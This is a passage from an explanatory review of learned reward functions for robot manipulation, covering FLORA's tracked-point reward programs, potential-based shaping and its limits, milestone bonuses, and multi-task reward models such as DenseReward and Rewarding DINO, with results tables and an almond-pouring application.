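FLORA computes its reward from the positions of tracked points on objects, not directly from the camera image. Someone first marks the relevant objects, such as the gripper, a box and its lid, in one reference picture, which takes about a minute for each kind of task. At the start of every attempt, an image-matching network finds the same objects, and a tracker follows points on them in three dimensions. FLORA expresses the points' positions relative to the objects, so neither the colour of the box nor its place on the table enters the reward.

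The second restriction is that the reward is a short computer program. It takes the tracked points and returns two things: a number for how far the task has progressed, called the potential, and the current stage of the task. FLORA finds the program as follows:

1. GPT-4.1, a language model, divides the task into stages and labels each moment of the five demonstrations with one.
2. It writes several candidate programs, each with adjustable numbers such as distances and weights.
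3. An optimiser tunes those numbers on three of the demonstrations.
4. The language model gets the best programs back, along with their scores on all five demonstrations and plots of their output, and revises them.

A program scores higher if it identifies the right stage, if its potential rises over time, and if that potential rarely falls from one step to the next. The last two criteria rest on much the same assumption as Finn and colleagues' second penalty. The search takes one to eight hours per task and doesn't use any attempts by the robot.

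That score has an obvious weakness, because a potential that only tracked elapsed time would do very well on it. To see what happens without the program, the researchers trained a neural network on the same tracked points with the same score. On new successful attempts, the network's output followed time even more closely than the program's did, with a rank correlation of 0.99 against 0.97. But the network was worse at recognising failure. On a mix of successes, partial successes and random motion, its correlation with the true ranking was 0.60, compared with 0.80 for the program.

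These comparisons used eight tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. The next table shows the results of the same ranking test after various changes. ReWiND, the strongest competing method, is a neural network trained on a large collection of robot data as well as the five demonstrations.

| Change | FLORA | ReWiND |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Object and gripper moved by 40 cm | 0.57 | 0.40 |
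| Camera turned by 30° | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Objects' colour and size changed | 0.53 | 0.45 |

FLORA was better throughout, although the changes clearly affected it too, and its lead was small for altered objects. *Beyond Pixels* calls the program's rigid geometry the decisive factor. The evidence looks more mixed for moved objects. Replacing the program with the network lowered the ranking score from 0.57 to 0.52, and removing the object-centred coordinates lowered it to 0.47.

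Training a policy on the reward is the harder test. In simulation, the policies reached 96% success on the four simple tasks. On the four difficult ones they reached 42%, nearly double the best rival's result. The researchers also trained a real Franka arm on three tasks. The table shows how many of 20 attempts succeeded after 20, 40 and 60 minutes of training.

| Task | Success signal alone | ReWiND | FLORA |
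|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 0, 0, 8 | 5, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Opening a box | 0, 0, 0 | 8, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 9 |

FLORA was faster on the first two tasks, but ReWiND had caught up by 40 minutes. The difference was larger in the transfer tests with frozen rewards, where policies trained with FLORA's reward succeeded on all five variants of the box task, while those trained with ReWiND's mostly failed.

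Five demonstrations were enough only when they were varied. In a simulated lever-pulling task, the researchers narrowed the range of positions the demonstrations covered and measured the ranking score again.

| Share of the range covered | Original positions | Moved positions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Half | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| One eighth | 0.89 | 0.17 |

Testing only the original positions would not have revealed the problem. So even a reward that uses only relative positions and is written as a short program can overfit to demonstrations that all look alike.

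### What potential-based shaping guarantees

Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour the designer didn't want, such as hovering near the target forever instead of putting the object down. *Beyond Pixels* claims to eliminate it "by construction", because FLORA pays the robot for changes in the potential and not for the potential itself. Without the milestone bonuses, the reward for a step from state s to state s′ is

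R′ = R + γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where R is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, φ is the potential and γ is the discount factor. Over an attempt of T steps, the potentials in between cancel:

total R′ = total R + γ^T φ(s_T) − φ(s_0)

The robot can't influence the potential at the start, and the term for the final state shrinks toward zero as the attempt gets longer. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that adding such terms never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that any other bonus for moving between states can change which policies are optimal, unless one assumes more about the environment.

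These are the same bonuses that make a learned reward ambiguous and stop cancelling when the dynamics change. But FLORA computes each bonus from the state the robot actually reaches, so they cancel under any dynamics.

However, the guarantee is only as good as R. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that even a completely wrong potential would leave the same policies optimal. R alone defines the task, and on the real arm it came from a separate classifier. If that classifier accepted a half-open box, half-opening the box would be optimal with or without shaping. The transfer results therefore depended on both the classifier recognising success with the new boxes and the potential helping the robot find it. The potential mattered, because with the classifier alone the robot never succeeded on any variant.

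Real attempts also end, and the potential of the final state then remains in the total reward. Suppose the robot can either hover safely, with a potential of 0.9, or try to place the object. Placing works 40% of the time and brings the potential to 1. Otherwise the robot drops the object and the potential falls to 0. Without shaping, success earns a reward of 1, so trying is worth 0.4 and hovering is worth 0. If the potential starts at 0 and there is no discounting, shaping makes trying worth 0.4 × (1 + 1) = 0.8 and hovering worth 0.9, so hovering becomes the better choice. The standard fix is to set the potential to zero in every final state, which makes trying worth 0.4 again and hovering worth 0.

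As a side effect, this remedy gives all attempts that miss the goal the same total return, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes. *Beyond Pixels* treats something very similar as a defect, because a robot that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment gets almost the same return as one that never grasps it. FLORA therefore adds milestones, which are bonuses for reaching a new highest level of the potential. The robot keeps these bonuses even if it later drops the object.

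The milestone bonuses take the same difference form, with a potential that depends on the best level so far. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that the guarantee extends to potentials that depend on the past. But the guarantee requires later losses to cancel the bonus. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that earns a milestone bonus of 1 on its first step then loses 0.01 on every later step. After 100 steps, the discounted losses have cancelled 63% of the bonus, and if the attempt stops there, the robot keeps the other 37%. A failed attempt can therefore leave a lasting reward, which the guarantee excludes. The theorem in *Beyond Pixels* covers attempts that continue indefinitely, so whether it applied to the robot depends on how the training treated the end of an attempt.

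The milestones may still be useful because they can help with learning, which the guarantee doesn't cover. In two simulated tasks, training was unstable with ordinary shaping and much steadier with milestones. Wiewiora (2003) shows that a learner that receives shaping bonuses makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials as its first estimates of future reward. A good potential can therefore speed up learning, while a bad one can waste an entire 30-minute training session even though it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. For instance, if a peg jams, the robot has to pull it back before trying again, and FLORA penalises the backward movement.

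So FLORA solves an easier problem than guided cost learning did, because Finn and colleagues' cost function had to define success as well as guide the robot towards it. The guarantee still holds if the potential changes during training, so a robot with a reliable success signal could refit its potential on every new instance without changing what counts as success.

### Reward models trained on many tasks

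Two other 2026 projects collect much more data so that one model can score performance on many tasks from images and a written instruction. Both datasets include failed attempts, which demonstrations lack.

In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to output a progress score between 0 and 1. For training data, they deliberately made a simulated robot miss its grasp, hit things, move jerkily or drop what it was carrying, and automatically scored each moment for progress. These simulated failures covered more than 60 objects. Data from three other collections brought the total to 26,579 attempts.

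On attempts kept out of training, its average error was 0.081, against 0.230 for the best existing model. The error rose to 0.131 when the training data included no failures. But the test attempts came from the same four collections as the training data, and the other models had not learned to score those collections in this way. The error also varied between collections. It ranged from 0.044 to 0.081 on simulated data and was 0.259 on real robots.

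The only test with an unseen object was putting a ball into a basket with a real robot arm. The robot succeeded in four of ten attempts after training with a completion signal alone, and in seven of ten after training that also used the model's scores. Chance could easily produce that difference. On a cup-stacking task, success rose from six to eight out of ten.

Fang and colleagues kept the completion signal in all their policy training, but they added the score itself instead of the change in score, so the guarantee for shaping doesn't apply. In their simulated tests, a robot that held a score of 0.9 for a whole episode would collect 0.9 in total, almost as much as the bonus of 1 for finishing. They don't report this happening, and the scores generally helped or did no harm.

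*Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) avoids inferring rewards by using 24 simulated tasks that already had hand-written ones. It trains a small network to reproduce those rewards' rankings from two camera images and an instruction. The training data includes random motion as well as expert behaviour, so the network also learns to score the clumsy states that a new policy starts in.

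The reward network ranked pairs of states correctly 93% of the time on the training tasks, but only 51% of the time, about chance, on closing a drawer, which was not in its training set. Krack and colleagues attribute the drop to the hand-written reward for that task, which is nearly always zero during random motion, while the network still gives graded scores. This may explain most of the drop, because the network did much better on expert attempts, where its rank correlation with the true reward fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. Still, a policy that starts from scratch spends its early training in states more like the random ones. The researchers trained policies on only eight tasks, all from the training set, so there is no evidence yet that this reward can be used to train a policy on a new task.

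They used their network's output as a potential, together with a success signal. They caution that the guarantee doesn't strictly apply, since an image may not show the whole state. This may be too cautious, because the potentials still cancel as long as each moment gets the same score when the robot reaches it and when the robot leaves it. However, details missing from the image can still make the score a poor guide.

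### What the pouring robot would need

Each of these methods has been at least as hard to set up as it looks, and each would need something different for the almond-pouring task. The two penalties from 2016 require only that the designer assume steady progress, but the pouring robot already used them. A learned starting point would require a model of how almonds fall and demonstrations of perhaps hundreds of related tasks with different cups, positions and contents.

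FLORA looks the most practical. Someone would mark the two cups, and a program could use the distance between them and the tilt of the upper one. Five demonstrations might be enough if they were spread over the whole table. The robot would also need a signal of success, which a kitchen scale under the target cup could provide. But with the scale, the robot could practise without inferring the goal from demonstrations, and the learned reward would only shorten that practice.

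A pretrained model would need the least work at the table if its training already included pouring. The failures Fang and colleagues simulated all occur in picking an object up and putting it down. None involve spilling, so someone would first have to simulate many spills and decide how to score them.
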